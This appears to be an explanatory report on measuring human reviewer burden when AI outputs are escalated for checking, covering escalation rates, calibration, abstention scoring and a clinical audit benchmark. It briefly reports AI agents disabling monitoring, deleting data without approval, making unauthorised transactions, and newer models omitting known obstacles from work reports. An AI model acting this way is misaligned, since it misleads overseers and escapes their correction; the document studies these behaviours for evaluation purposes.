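# Reviewer burden as a measure in AI safety evaluation

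## What is reviewer burden, and do evaluations report it today?

Reviewer burden is the human time and attention needed to check a given volume of an AI system's outputs in use. Organisations that give AI consequential work often keep a person in the process, for example a clerk who approves payments or an engineer who reads code before it goes live. Some laws also rely on human oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can check, gives the example of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human overseers who can detect anomalies in high-risk systems and deal with them. Two equally accurate systems can take very different amounts of time to check, and safety evaluations could report that time alongside accuracy. It is difficult to measure reviewer burden without favouring a model that is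 confidently wrong and so never triggers a review.

### One output, from the model to its use

An insurer might use a model to read claims and draft a decision on each. For a water-damaged ceiling, the model drafts a decision to pay and attaches a score of 0.97, its estimate of the chance that the decision is right. That score is the routing signal, the number (often the model's stated confidence) that determines which outputs a person sees. The insurer's threshold is 0.9, so the system releases the draft and the insurer pays. If the score were 0.7, the system would escalate the claim, which means sending it to a person for a decision before it takes effect. The draft would wait in a review queue until a reviewer approved, corrected or rejected it.

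The escalation rate is the share of outputs that the system escalates to human review. Coverage is the remaining share, which the system releases without review. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among released outputs. A risk-coverage curve plots that error rate against coverage.

Suppose the model drafts 10,000 decisions a day, 400 of them wrong, and the system escalates 500 for review, including 150 of the wrong ones. Reviewers detect 120 of these and miss 30, so their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs put before them that they detect, is 80%. The other 250 wrong decisions have high scores and are never escalated. These are confident errors, meaning wrong outputs that trigger no review because they show no sign of doubt. Escaped errors are all the errors that reach use, whether or not a reviewer saw them, and here they number 280. If the reviewers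 correct everything they detect, 97.2% of the day's final decisions are right. An insurer with a reliability target of 99%, meaning the share of final results that must be correct after any human review, would miss it by 1.8 percentage points.

The insurer would not know most of these numbers. It can estimate the catch rate by adding known mistakes (seeded errors) to the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. It can estimate how many errors escaped by having somebody check a random sample of released outputs (an audit sample). Both methods take reviewer time, so the total should include that time.

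People also check AI outputs during testing, but that work is separate from reviewer burden in deployment. Experts write and grade benchmark answers, and testers try to break a model's safeguards before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. This work ends with the test, while reviewer burden in deployment grows with every additional output. A benchmark of 500 questions needs 500 gradings however many people later use the model.

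### The load identity

The basic calculation has three factors:

**reviewer minutes = outputs × escalation rate × minutes per review**

The insurer has 10,000 outputs a day, 5% of which are escalated. Each review takes 4 minutes, so the daily workload is 10,000 × 0.05 × 4 = 2,000 minutes. A reviewer with six productive hours a day can cover 360 minutes, so the insurer needs about 5.6 reviewers. This estimate doesn't account for sick days or for claims that arrive in a burst and have to wait.

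Total review time is proportional to both the escalation rate and the time per review, so doubling either has the same effect. An escalation rate published alone is therefore a poor measure of reviewer burden. A system that escalates 2% of its outputs with only "please check" may take up more of a reviewer's day than one that escalates 5% and marks the doubtful line in each.

Naito compares the same product with the time available. If V is the number of outputs that need review, L the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C the total reviewer time available, then substantive review is possible only if V × L ≤ C. In the insurer's case, V is the 500 escalated claims. If the insurer employed four reviewers instead of six, they would have 1,440 minutes for 2,000 minutes of work. They could leave 140 claims unreviewed, spend just under three minutes on each claim instead of four,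 or combine the two.

This is why reviewer burden matters for safety as well as budgets. A safeguard that needs more attention than reviewers can give doesn't provide the intended protection, even though the procedure still requires a human decision on every escalated claim and every claim may still carry a reviewer's initials. The shortfall can also look like progress, because the log includes only the errors that reviewers catch. In Naito's notation, with p the probability that an output is wrong and d the probability that a reviewer detects the error, an institution observes V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). In the insurer's queue, which contains 150 errors, reviewers with a catch rate of 80% log 120 and miss 30. If hurried reviewers catch only 60%, they log 90 and miss 60. A manager who reads the log sees the model's error count fall by a quarter, although the model made the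 same number of errors.

Hiring helps for a while, but Naito shows that load growing at a compound rate eventually overtakes capacity that grows only linearly, however much slack there was at the start. If load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years. Load can also jump. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, which the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. Naito cautions that the inequality is an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions and that it applies where anyone may submit. A hospital department whose own caseload sets the volume may well keep pace, although the arithmetic of a single day applies there too.

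### False alarms, base rates and calibration

Harmless outputs can make up much of a review queue. An alarm on a harmless output is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that trigger an alarm. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 needless reviews per million harmless outputs. At 4 minutes each, those reviews take 40,000 minutes, or about 111 working days of six productive hours.

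What a reviewer experiences is closer to precision, the share of alarms that are justified. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all outputs that really are harmful. With b for the base rate, r for the share of harmful outputs that the detector flags, and f for the false positive rate:

**precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))**

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some sense of how small b can be. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, with the new model in place of the old one. An automated monitor graded each result for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 tasks, or 0.063%, at severity 3 or higher, which includes deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring systems. This flag rate is not a true base rate, since the monitor can err in both directions, but it can stand in for b here. At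 that rate, there would be about 630 harmful outputs alongside the million harmless ones. With a generous r of 90%, the detector flags 567 of the harmful outputs along with the 10,000 harmless ones. Precision is therefore 5.4%, so a reviewer opens about nineteen flagged cases for each harmful one.

In the same simulation, reviewer burden depends heavily on the severity threshold the developer sets. The monitor flagged 13.62% of the tasks, about 7,400, at severity 1 or 2, mostly for things like overstated confidence or exaggerated claims of success. Reading each of these for 4 minutes, which is surely too short for a long coding session, would take a person 82 working days. Reading the 34 severe flags would take a little over two hours. Severity 4 stands for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI reports that every flag at that level so far has been a false alarm or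 has come from a synthetic test. Whoever reviews the next one from real work will therefore know that all the earlier ones from real work were false.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence, which is the routing signal, matches its record. Of the outputs it gives 90% confidence, nine in ten should be right. In the insurer's case, suppose the 9,500 released decisions carried an average confidence of 99%. A calibrated model would have made about 95 errors among them. This model made 250, so it was overconfident, which can't be detected from the length of the queue.

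Good calibration is also not enough for good routing. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help choose which answers a person should see because they are all the same. Routing needs scores that separate wrong outputs from right ones. If those scores are also calibrated, an operator can choose a threshold and roughly estimate how many errors it will let through.

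### What developers publish

Benchmarks mostly report how often a model gets the task right. A length adjustment to HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians' questions, comes close to accounting for the reader's attention. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points from an answer's score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI adjusts for length partly because needlessly long answers are less useful to clinicians, although nobody timed clinicians reading the answers. The adjustment also guards against inflated scores, since longer answers have more chances to satisfy a grading rubric.

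System cards, in which developers describe their testing of a new model, are much broader. The GPT-6 Astra card reports how often the model handles harmful requests safely and compares its refusals of legitimate requests with those of earlier models. Its test of factual accuracy uses conversations in which users had reported an error, and measures how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Neither measure accounts for how sure the model sounded, which a reviewer would want to know when deciding where to look.

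The most telling gap is in OpenAI's test of agents working in simulated offices, with email, web browsers and sales software. OpenAI ran its models with and without a confirmation policy, which sets out when the agent must stop for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra did much better without the policy and gained less from it, going from 3.4% to 3.0%. These results are good evidence that asking first prevents harm, but an agent that asked before every click would presumably also score well. OpenAI does not report alongside the results how often its agents asked, so a reader cannot tell whether the improvement required one interruption per task or fifteen.

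The card also reports a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises. The model often (81%) tried to get the user's permission for certain actions, and sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The 81% figure is a kind of escalation rate, but it can't stand in for ordinary use because the test was built to tempt the model out of bounds. OpenAI writes that its internal monitoring "pages humans" who can stop a workload, but it doesn't say how many pages go out in a week or how many people answer them.

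Anthropic's September card covers false positives in detail. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. These block rates don't measure escalation to human reviewers. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and escalates (Anthropic's word) suspicious exchanges to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older Claude model then takes over the flagged request. A false alarm therefore gives the user a weaker answer but takes up no reviewer time. The card's table of contents covers more than two hundred pages and has no heading for human review time.

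The newest documents don't highlight reviewer burden either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, opens with seven safety highlights and has a page on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They range from hacking ability to the model's awareness that it is being tested, and none is about the human time that oversight takes, though one is relevant to it. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports on finished work. A reviewer who relies on such a report has to find the obstacle unaided, so the check takes longer or fails. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December 3, sorts the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and has no heading for reviewers' effort.

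Developers do publish costs in money and computing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. At Anthropic's price, an output of 1,000 tokens costs 4 cents. A four-minute review by someone paid $30 an hour costs $2, so if one output in twenty needs review, it adds an average of 10 cents per output. On those assumptions, the unpublished cost of review is two and a half times the published cost of the output tokens.

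A carefully reported result can still be hard to interpret if it leaves out the effect on reviewers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it must answer without looking anything up. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, within the margin of error. If an organisation that sends every abstention to a person switched to the newer model, counting only reviewer minutes would make the switch look like an improvement, even though more wrong answers would get through.

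## Why does counting escalations alone reward confident errors?

An escalation count falls whenever a model asks for less review, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose three models each produce 1,000 outputs and get 100 of them wrong. Model A escalates 150 outputs, including 80 of the wrong ones. Model B escalates none, and Model C escalates all 1,000. B has the best possible escalation count, yet all 100 of its wrong outputs are used unreviewed, compared with 20 of A's. Counting only unreviewed errors is also unfair, because it ranks C first even though people have to check everything C produces.

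A single total can include both reviews and escaped errors. Each review adds 1 to the total and each escaped error adds c, so one escaped error counts as much as c reviews. We assume for now that reviewers catch and correct every error they see.

**total cost = escalations + c × escaped errors**

If an error costs as much as c reviews, A costs 150 + 20c reviews, B costs 100c and C costs 1,000. When c is 10, A costs 350 and the other two cost 1,000 each. A becomes cheaper than B once c exceeds 1.875 (150 ÷ 80), so B is the right choice only where errors cost very little, as they might with automatic tags in a photo library. C becomes cheaper than A once c exceeds 42.5 (850 ÷ 20), which is $85 at $2 a review. An insurer that loses several hundred dollars on a typical wrong decision would therefore do better to check every claim than to rely on A's flags.

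The escalation rate also does not measure whether a model escalates the right outputs. A Model D that made the same 100 errors but escalated 150 outputs at random would have the same escalation rate as A. On average, it would escalate 15 of the errors and let 85 through. If each missed error counts as c reviews, D's total is 150 + 85c. D is never the best option, because reviewing nothing would give a lower total when c is below 10, and reviewing everything would give a lower total when c is above 10.

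### Chow's rule

The same costs determine whether a single output is worth escalating. Let q be the chance that the output is wrong and r the cost of a review. Releasing the output costs q × c on average, while escalating it costs r. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

**q > r / c**

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) credits Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections. The rule also gives the error cost that a threshold implies. The insurer escalates claims with a confidence below 0.9, where q is above 0.1. That makes sense if a wrong decision costs $20, ten times as much as a review. If a wrong decision costs $1,000, the threshold should be 0.998.

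Real reviewers miss some errors. With a catch rate of s, escalation costs r plus (1 − s) × q × c for the errors that the reviewer misses. It is cheaper than release when r + (1 − s)qc < qc, which simplifies to

**q > r / (s × c)**

A weaker reviewer justifies fewer escalations, because each review prevents less harm. At a catch rate of 80%, A is the best of the first three models by this formula when c is between about 2.3 and 53, instead of between 1.875 and 42.5. The formula still assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong, and that s stays the same however many outputs they read. Measured catch rates, covered in a later section, cast doubt on the second assumption.

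### How common scores treat an abstention

A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". If a person then takes over, the abstention is an escalation. Most published scores cover only what the model does, so they have to assign abstentions a value of their own. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) gives an abstention the same value as a wrong answer. The hallucination rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly) gives an abstention the same value as a right answer. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy gives an abstention a value midway between those of a right and a wrong answer.

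Treating every escalation as an abstention gives these scores for the four models:

| Model | Escalated | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Accuracy minus hallucination rate | Error rate among released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 83.0% | 2.0% | 81.0% | 2.4% |
| B | 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| C | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| D (random) | 150 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 68.0% | 10.0% |

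B has the highest accuracy and C the lowest hallucination rate. D has a lower hallucination rate than B even though it withholds answers at random. If a model has an error rate e and releases a random share k of its answers, its hallucination rate is k × e. Withholding half of the answers halves the rate, but each released answer is as likely to be wrong as before. The last column makes this visible, but it doesn't account for how few answers a model may have released.

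Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another answers 80% and gets 90% of them right. The first has a hallucination rate of 0.05% and an accuracy of 4.95%, while the second has a hallucination rate of 8% and an accuracy of 72%. Neither score shows which model is better at choosing which answers to withhold, because the second might also be right 99% of the time on the 5% of answers in which it is most confident.

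### Grading that rewards guessing

Scores also influence how developers build models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that right-or-wrong grading trains models to guess. Under such grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. A model asked for a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point by naming a random date and nothing by saying it doesn't know. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

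Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its grading guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers use scores like these to choose training data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a few extra tests for hallucination to have little effect while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

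In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of the questions and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. This is much like the comparison between A and B.

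The *Nature* paper also tests a simple safeguard on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that it also cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14% and raised abstentions from about 7% to 44%. A developer who looked only at accuracy or only at escalations would reject the safeguard. Per 100 questions, it adds 37 reviews and prevents 30 errors. With a perfect reviewer, that is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than about 1.2 reviews.

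### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target to existing benchmarks. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which the 2026 version corrects.) Because the question states the penalty, a model can guess when mistakes lose no points and be more cautious when they do.

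Terven and colleagues use a rescaled version of this score, which can be called threshold utility:

**utility = ((1 − t) × correct − t × wrong) / all questions**

Suppose a right answer adds 1 − t to the score, a wrong answer subtracts t, and an abstention adds 0. An answer with probability p of being right then adds p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t on average. This is positive only when p exceeds t, so the best policy is to answer those questions and abstain on the rest.

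With a perfect reviewer, this is Chow's rule again. If t is set to 1 − r/c, the utility equals the average saving per question compared with reviewing everything, measured in escaped errors. At t = 0.9, where one error counts as much as ten reviews, A scores 0.065 and both B and C score 0. A's total, counted in reviews, was 650 lower than the total for reviewing everything. Dividing 650 by 1,000 questions and by 10 reviews per error gives 0.065. An evaluator who publishes a confidence target has therefore also stated how many reviews an error is worth.

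In the *Nature* test, when the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models were overconfident at penalties of 3 and 9. They scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

The incentive argument is sound for the test score, but it is less clear that changing the score will produce models that abstain well. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, with threshold utility as its reward and found no consistent gains, though each run used only 504 questions. A separate selector, trained to judge whether the model's answers were right, did better. On one set of trivia questions, its coverage was 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the original model's confidence, and its error rate among released answers was 14.5%, compared with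 23.0%. On a second set, the selector scored worse than abstaining every time.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained with a reward for abstaining hardly changed its coverage when they retrained it with different rewards. They got better results by training for accuracy alone and leaving the decision to withhold an answer to a separate confidence estimator. This suggests accuracy training does little harm if a separate estimator handles the routing. But accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the estimator needed refitting afterwards. An operator who upgrades to a more accurate model and keeps the old routing signal could get worse routing.

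Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that responds well to stated penalties may behave differently in ordinary use. Their three categories also don't cover hedged answers or clarifying questions, both of which can take up a reviewer's time.

### Risk-coverage curves

Models A, B and C could be the same model with different escalation thresholds. A would escalate nothing, like B, if its threshold were zero, and everything, like C, if its threshold were above every score. The differences in their escalation counts may therefore reflect only the operator's settings.

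A risk-coverage curve shows all the settings at once. An evaluator ranks the outputs by confidence, releases them one at a time, starting with the most confident, and records the error rate among those released so far. Model A's result is one point on its curve, at 85% coverage and a 2.4% error rate. D's random selection gives a flat line at a 10% error rate.

The area under the curve averages the error rate over all levels of coverage. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, random ranking gives an area of 0.10. Perfect ranking keeps the error rate at zero until coverage reaches 90%, which gives an area of about 0.005. Between these values, a smaller area means that the confidence scores better separate wrong outputs from right ones. However, the area gives 5% coverage as much weight as 95%, and an insurer that needs to automate most of its claims has no use for results at low coverage.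 Two curves can also cross, so the model with the smaller area may be worse at the coverage an operator needs. The next section covers comparison at a fixed reliability target, which avoids this problem.

Some models have no adjustable threshold because they learned during training when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues compare such a model with others at matched coverage, by adjusting the others' thresholds until they answer the same share of questions. Any remaining difference in error rate must come from giving better answers or from choosing better which answers to withhold. With the strongest confidence estimator, 84.6% of an ordinary model's withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84.3% for the model trained to abstain, so the trained model's remaining advantage came from better answers.

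### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Calibration is measured on average over groups of outputs, so a calibrated model can still be poor at identifying its own errors. In the extreme case, it gives every answer the same confidence.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem when they trained a small model to decide, before attempting a maths problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve in at least one of five attempts. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. These figures imply that, per 1,000 problems, it handed over 176, including 102 it could have solved, and attempted 108 it couldn't solve. If people had received the 176 problems, more than half of their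 work would have been unnecessary.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p and the stated probability is x, the expected score is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when x equals p. A wrong answer stated at 99% adds 0.98 to the sum being averaged, and one stated at 50% adds 0.25. The Brier score removes the incentive to exaggerate confidence that remains when a model is scored on accuracy and escalation counts.

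A good Brier score doesn't ensure good routing. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer has a Brier score of 0.09. Suppose another model with the same accuracy assigns 70% to all its right answers and 50% to all its wrong ones. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.106, yet escalating answers below 60% would catch every error and nothing else. Terven and colleagues warn that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They report it alongside ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The second model's ROC AUC is 1, the maximum, while the first model's is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Recalibration can correct the second model's confidence levels, but it can't separate the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, because they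 all have the same confidence.

The Brier score also assumes how bad an escaped error is compared with a review. Averaging threshold utility evenly over t from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from sign, scale and a term that depends only on accuracy. Half of those thresholds are below 0.5, where an escaped error counts as less than twice as bad as a review, and only 1% are above 0.99, where it counts as more than a hundred times as bad. For a hospital or a bank, a score averaged over the thresholds it might use would be more informative.

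### Obstacles missing from a report

All these scores need either a stated confidence or an explicit abstention. An agent's report on a finished job often has neither, so a reviewer has to judge from the text whether the work needs a closer look. For example, OpenAI saw in two tests that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had an increased tendency to leave out known obstacles, such as a missing file. According to the system card highlights that Mowshowitz reproduces, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, so an average over all the tests could easily hide the change.

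Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 of the jobs it completes, and a manager opens every report that mentions one. If the agent mentions 90 of the obstacles, the manager opens 90 reports and 10 obstacles stay hidden. If it mentions only 60, the manager opens a third fewer reports and the number of hidden obstacles quadruples. The agent's work is no better in the second case, but anyone who measured reviewer burden by the number of reports opened would record an improvement.

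Omitting a known obstacle from a report differs from being mistaken about a fact, so better calibration about uncertain facts wouldn't necessarily prevent it. A test can catch the omission by planting an obstacle and checking whether the report mentions it. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Under the manager's rule, those instructions would also increase the number of reports to open, so the safer setting would have the worse escalation count.

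## How can review demand be compared at equal reliability?

A fairer way to compare systems is to fix the share of final results that must be correct, then measure how much review each system needs to reach it. Models A, B and D from the last section each make 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the reviewer is perfect and the reliability target is 98%, A meets the target by escalating 150 outputs, which leaves 20 errors. B escalates nothing, so all 100 errors remain. If B's confidence scores carry no information, its operator can only choose outputs for review at random, as D does, and must escalate 800 to leave 20 errors, more than five times as many as A.

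### From saved runs to a tested threshold

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this comparison. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and most of its developers work at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company.

The evaluator runs an AI agent without human help on cases with known answers, and saves each result, the agent's stated confidence and whether the result was right. The agent finishes before anyone decides whether to escalate its work, so the confidence threshold for escalation doesn't affect what it does. The evaluator can therefore try every threshold on the same saved runs.

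Each threshold gives a reliability for the agent and its reviewers together:

**reliability = coverage × accuracy of released outputs + escalation rate × reviewer success**

Reviewer success is the share of escalated cases that end with a correct result, whereas the catch rate counts only the outputs that were wrong to begin with. The insurer's reviewers leave 30 of 500 escalated claims wrong, so their success is 94%, although their catch rate is 80%. The released decisions are 97.4% right, and the formula gives 0.95 × 0.974 + 0.05 × 0.94 = 97.2%, as before.

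The evaluator then picks the threshold that meets the target with the least reviewer burden. If every review is equally burdensome, that is the threshold with the fewest escalations.

If an evaluator tries many thresholds and keeps the best, that threshold may only happen to suit the cases it was chosen on. The evaluator therefore chooses the threshold on one part of the cases (the development set) and tests it unchanged on held-out cases. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability, a figure that the true value very probably exceeds, meets the target. If the system fails, the evaluator may not adjust the threshold and try again on the same held-out cases.

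When a person can interrupt an agent partway through a task, the evaluator has to run the agent again under each oversight policy, because saved runs don't show what the agent would do after an interruption. The READY framework allows for this, but Chatrath and colleagues have so far tested only review of finished work.

### The clinical audit study

Their test case is clinical audit, the checking of patient records after the event, for example to see whether staff followed a protocol. The cases come from a companion paper, *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which turned 25 audit questions into 750 cases using anonymised records from one large academic hospital. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the relevant blood tests, apply the published criteria and answer yes, no, or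 one of two versions of "can't tell" (the data are missing, or they are medically ambiguous). A justified "can't tell" counts as correct. The agent also states its confidence as a percentage, which is the routing signal.

Chatrath and colleagues studied 16 systems, each consisting of a model and the software through which it uses tools. They randomly split the cases into a development half for choosing thresholds and a held-out half for testing them, with 375 cases in each, and set a reliability target of 76%. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the escalated cases right, but no clinician reviewed those cases. To allow for luck in choosing a threshold, they required 81% reliability on the development half. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this five-point margin passed the held-out test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

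A target of 76% is low for medicine, but the best system got only 76.1% of all 750 cases right without review. Reviewed work is assumed to be 90% accurate, and released work was less accurate than that at every threshold, so no system can exceed 90% overall. To reach a target of 85%, every system had to escalate more than nine cases in ten.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost level on the development half, with 72.8% and 72.5% of their verdicts right. On the held-out half, GPT-5.4 needed review on 147 cases (39.2%), about a third more than Sonnet 5's 111 (29.6%). Both qualified, but GPT-5.4's estimated reliability was slightly lower, at 82.8% compared with 85.6% for Sonnet 5 (0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9).

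Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to the routing signal. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did, with an ROC AUC of 0.681 compared with 0.601, where 0.5 is chance. In the half of the development cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. Accuracy and ROC AUC were essentially uncorrelated across the 16 systems, so an accuracy ranking would not have predicted this difference. None of the signals was strong, and the best had an ROC AUC of 0.711.

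Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were nearly tied in accuracy on the half of the cases used to set the thresholds, but this was partly luck. Over all 750 cases, Chatrath and colleagues report accuracies of 73.9% for Sonnet 5 and 71.1% for GPT-5.4, which implies about 75% and 69% on the held-out half. Routing is still a good explanation for the difference in review, because the thresholds came from the half where the models were level. But Sonnet 5's higher final reliability is probably also partly due to better verdicts.

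One audit case involved a patient with liver disease and fluid in the abdomen. The record contained no test of the fluid, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection, and the correct answer was that data were missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict anyway, with confidence between 78% and 100%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was 100% confident, so its error would escape review unless every answer was reviewed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer with 0% confidence, so any threshold above zero would send it to a clinician unnecessarily.

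Reviews can also be routed by the verdict itself, not just by stated confidence. Chatrath and colleagues escalated every "can't tell" verdict regardless of confidence and applied a confidence threshold only to the rest. Contrary to their expectations, this needed slightly fewer reviews on average than applying the threshold to every verdict (48.9% of cases instead of 53.0%), because "can't tell" verdicts were right only about half the time and definite ones about three-quarters of the time. An operator who used both signals might do better still.

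### Why one target can mislead

GLM-5.2 would rank first on review rate alone, since it needed review on only 10.9% of cases, but it was the only system that did not qualify. Its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but the lower bound of 72.5% was below it. Since GLM-5.2 released 89% of the cases without review, its result depended almost entirely on its own verdicts, and even perfect reviewers would have raised the bound by only 1.1 points. The threshold also came from the development half of the cases, where GLM-5.2 did better. It got 75.7% of those right and, judging by its score on all 750, about 71.5% of the held-out ones. A margin large enough for it to qualify would have raised its review rate to 32.0%, above the 21.3% for GPT-5.5 and 22.4% for Claude Opus 5.

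Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a clinician, so its 90% reliability is the success rate assumed for the reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues don't count this as a deployment. The model's stated confidence took only five different values, which left few thresholds to choose from, and none short of full review reached 81% on the development half. Bad luck seems to have contributed as well as the coarse scores, because the threshold chosen for a lower target of 71% escalated 33.6% of the held-out cases and had a lower bound of 80.8%, which would also have met the 76% target. But an evaluator who switched to that threshold after seeing this result would need to test it on new cases.

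Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best ROC AUC in the study but needed 61.9% review, while MiniMax-M3, which had the same accuracy on the development half, needed 33.9%. Qwen-3.7-Plus had no reachable threshold close to the reliability target. The threshold that met the target with the least review gave an estimated reliability of 87.4%, so an organisation would be doing extra review to get 11 points more reliability than it required.

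The ranking of these systems depends heavily on the target. The table gives the share of held-out cases that each system escalated:

| System | 71% target | 76% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% (did not qualify) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1% (did not qualify) | 10.9% (did not qualify) | 37.6% |
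| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 22.7% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.9% | 33.9% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen-3.7-Plus needs a third less review than MiniMax-M3 at a reliability target of 71%, nearly twice as much at 76%, and about the same at 80%. The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 grows from half a point to almost 18 points. A developer who chooses the target after seeing the results could pick one that favors its own model.

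A curve of review rate against reliability target avoids this. Jumps caused by coarse confidence scores appear as steps, and readers can look up their own target. Unlike a risk-coverage curve, it also includes reviewers' errors. For an organisation whose target is 76%, however, Qwen-3.7-Plus's overshoot means extra review, whatever the curve shows at other targets.

### Work saved over sampling

Researchers who screen documents have long compared review work at a fixed level of quality, usually 95% recall, which means the team finds 95% of the relevant records. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and reviewers may have to read thousands of titles and abstracts to find a few relevant ones. Software can rank the records so that people read the most promising first and stop early.

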